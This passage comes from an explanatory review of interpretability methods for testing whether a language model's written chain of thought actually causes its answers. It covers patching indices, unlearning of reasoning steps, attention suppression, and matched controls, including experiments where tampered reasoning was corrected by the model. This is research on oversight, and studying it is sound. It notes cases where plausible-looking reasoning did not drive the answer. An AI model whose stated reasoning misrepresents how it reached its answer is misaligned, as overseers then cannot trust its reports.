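with safeguards for very small values. If the falls are 0.30 and 0.10, the index is 0.5. If both are 0.30, the index is zero, because patching the reasoning did no more damage than patching something else.

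In models from three families, the reasoning's influence was usually concentrated in a narrow range of layers. Models trained for reasoning tended to score higher on the index than larger models without that training. In some cases the index was near zero even though the reasoning looked plausible.

*Bypassing the Rationale* defines "bypass" as one minus the index, but a low index doesn't show that the model reached its answer without the reasoning, because the reasoning and the control positions might both matter a great deal. The index also measures a proportion, not the size of an effect, so falls of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same 0.5 as falls ten times as large, provided they exceed the minimum. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) raises the related question of whether it should count as mediation at all when a patch restores an answer after someone has tampered with the reasoning.

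A control can also undermine the original interpretation. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) studied two old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few active features. They took features from a prompt with three worked solutions and inserted them into a run on the same problem without examples. This raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model, but had no reliable effect or did harm in the smaller one.

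But features chosen at random often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the two prompts. The researchers infer that useful information is spread over many features. It is equally possible that the size of a feature's difference had little to do with its influence. The researchers changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment concerns worked examples supplied to the model rather than steps it wrote.

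### Hiding a step or unlearning it

Attention suppression hides a reasoning step from later positions by setting the attention weights for that step to zero, although its words remain in the text. Bogdan and colleagues hid one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Their results agreed only loosely with those from resampling.

One likely reason is that the later sentences stay in place, so the model can still read any result they repeat. Such a gap in the text also never occurs in ordinary use, so the gap itself may cause part of the change in the model's predictions.

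Unlearning changes the model itself. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train a model to make one of its own reasoning steps less likely, while keeping its other predictions close to what they were. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and they count the whole chain as faithful if it has at least one such step. Zaman and Srivastava note that the test applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Tutek and colleagues checked that the models had lost the targeted information but kept their general abilities.

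In mathematics, a reasoning step often makes sense only after the steps before it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, therefore keep the earlier reasoning. They ask the model for an immediate answer just before the step, so that it can't write new reasoning to make up for a missing step. The step's score is how much the model's confidence in that answer changes after it unlearns the step. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was about the same whether the model had unlearned high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so the scores don't merely reflect how much the training harmed the model.

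The model doesn't see the words of the step in either test. Suppose unlearning "204 + 400 = 604" also changes the answer to 204 + 443 when the model answers directly. The same stored knowledge of addition is then a common cause of the step and the answer. In that case, unlearning the step is like Leamer's cloud seeding, which changes both the forecast and the weather.

### When the experiment changes the mechanism

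Changing one step shows that step's normal influence only if the rest of the model keeps working as before, and Kang and colleagues found that it may not. When they overwrote numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's additions, the model's next output often didn't follow the change. For the second of the three sums, the output followed the change only 21.1% of the time.

They suspected that the model was reacting to the mistake. They let it continue after an altered number and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 44 of them and used the altered number to reach a wrong answer in only 2.

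Kang and colleagues next changed the activations at the altered number one layer at a time. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually carried through to the next output. When they changed an earlier or later layer, the model mostly gave the original number. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies, so a change made after them goes undetected, while a change in the last layers comes too late to have an effect.

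To test this more directly, they recorded the model's attention on 20 other additions and imposed it on the additions with altered numbers.

| Attention during the test | Output follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from additions without alterations | 73.3% |
| Copied from additions with alterations | 14.7% |

Overwriting the number therefore changed how the model used it. With attention as it is in an ordinary run, the altered number determined the next output nearly three quarters of the time. An experimenter who saw only the 21.1% would wrongly conclude that this step rarely matters.

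This violates the invariance that Leamer required. The relation between one sum and the next holds while the model writes its own text, but overwriting a number changes it. A central bank has the same problem if people respond to a new policy by behaving differently. Kang and colleagues could freeze attention to find out how much its response mattered, which a central bank can't do with people's behaviour. But the 73.3% describes an artificial combination of normal attention and a wrong number, and other parts of the model may still have reacted to the error.

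A patch can create an effect as well as hide one. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others (2024) in which changing a representation that normally has no influence activated a dormant pathway and altered the output.

### What matched controls can correct

A matched control, such as the last row of the table above, applies the same intervention at the same strength but leaves out the content under study. The main experiment copied attention from other additions. The control copied attention too, but the model followed the altered number less often, in 14.7% of cases. The difference must come from what the attention patterns contained, not from the copying itself.

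In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations from just before the text named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The text then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases. It did so in 8.6% of cases when the replacement activations came from a random position in the same chain, and in 0.3% when they were random noise of the same size. So the effect depended on which candidate the activations represented, not on the disturbance. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap.

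In an earlier experiment, they tried steering and first checked whether it could change the answer when applied just before the model wrote it. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of the experiment. Without this check, they might have reported that the internal state had no influence on the answer.

A control corrects only for side effects that it shares with the main test. If a false sum shifts the model's attention, a control that uses a harmless rewording will not remove that shift from the result, so the control needs a false sum as well. A control also cannot reveal an influence hidden by compensation. If the model can read 604 from a repeated line, neither the patch nor its control will change the answer, and the difference between them will be zero however much the model relied on the original line.
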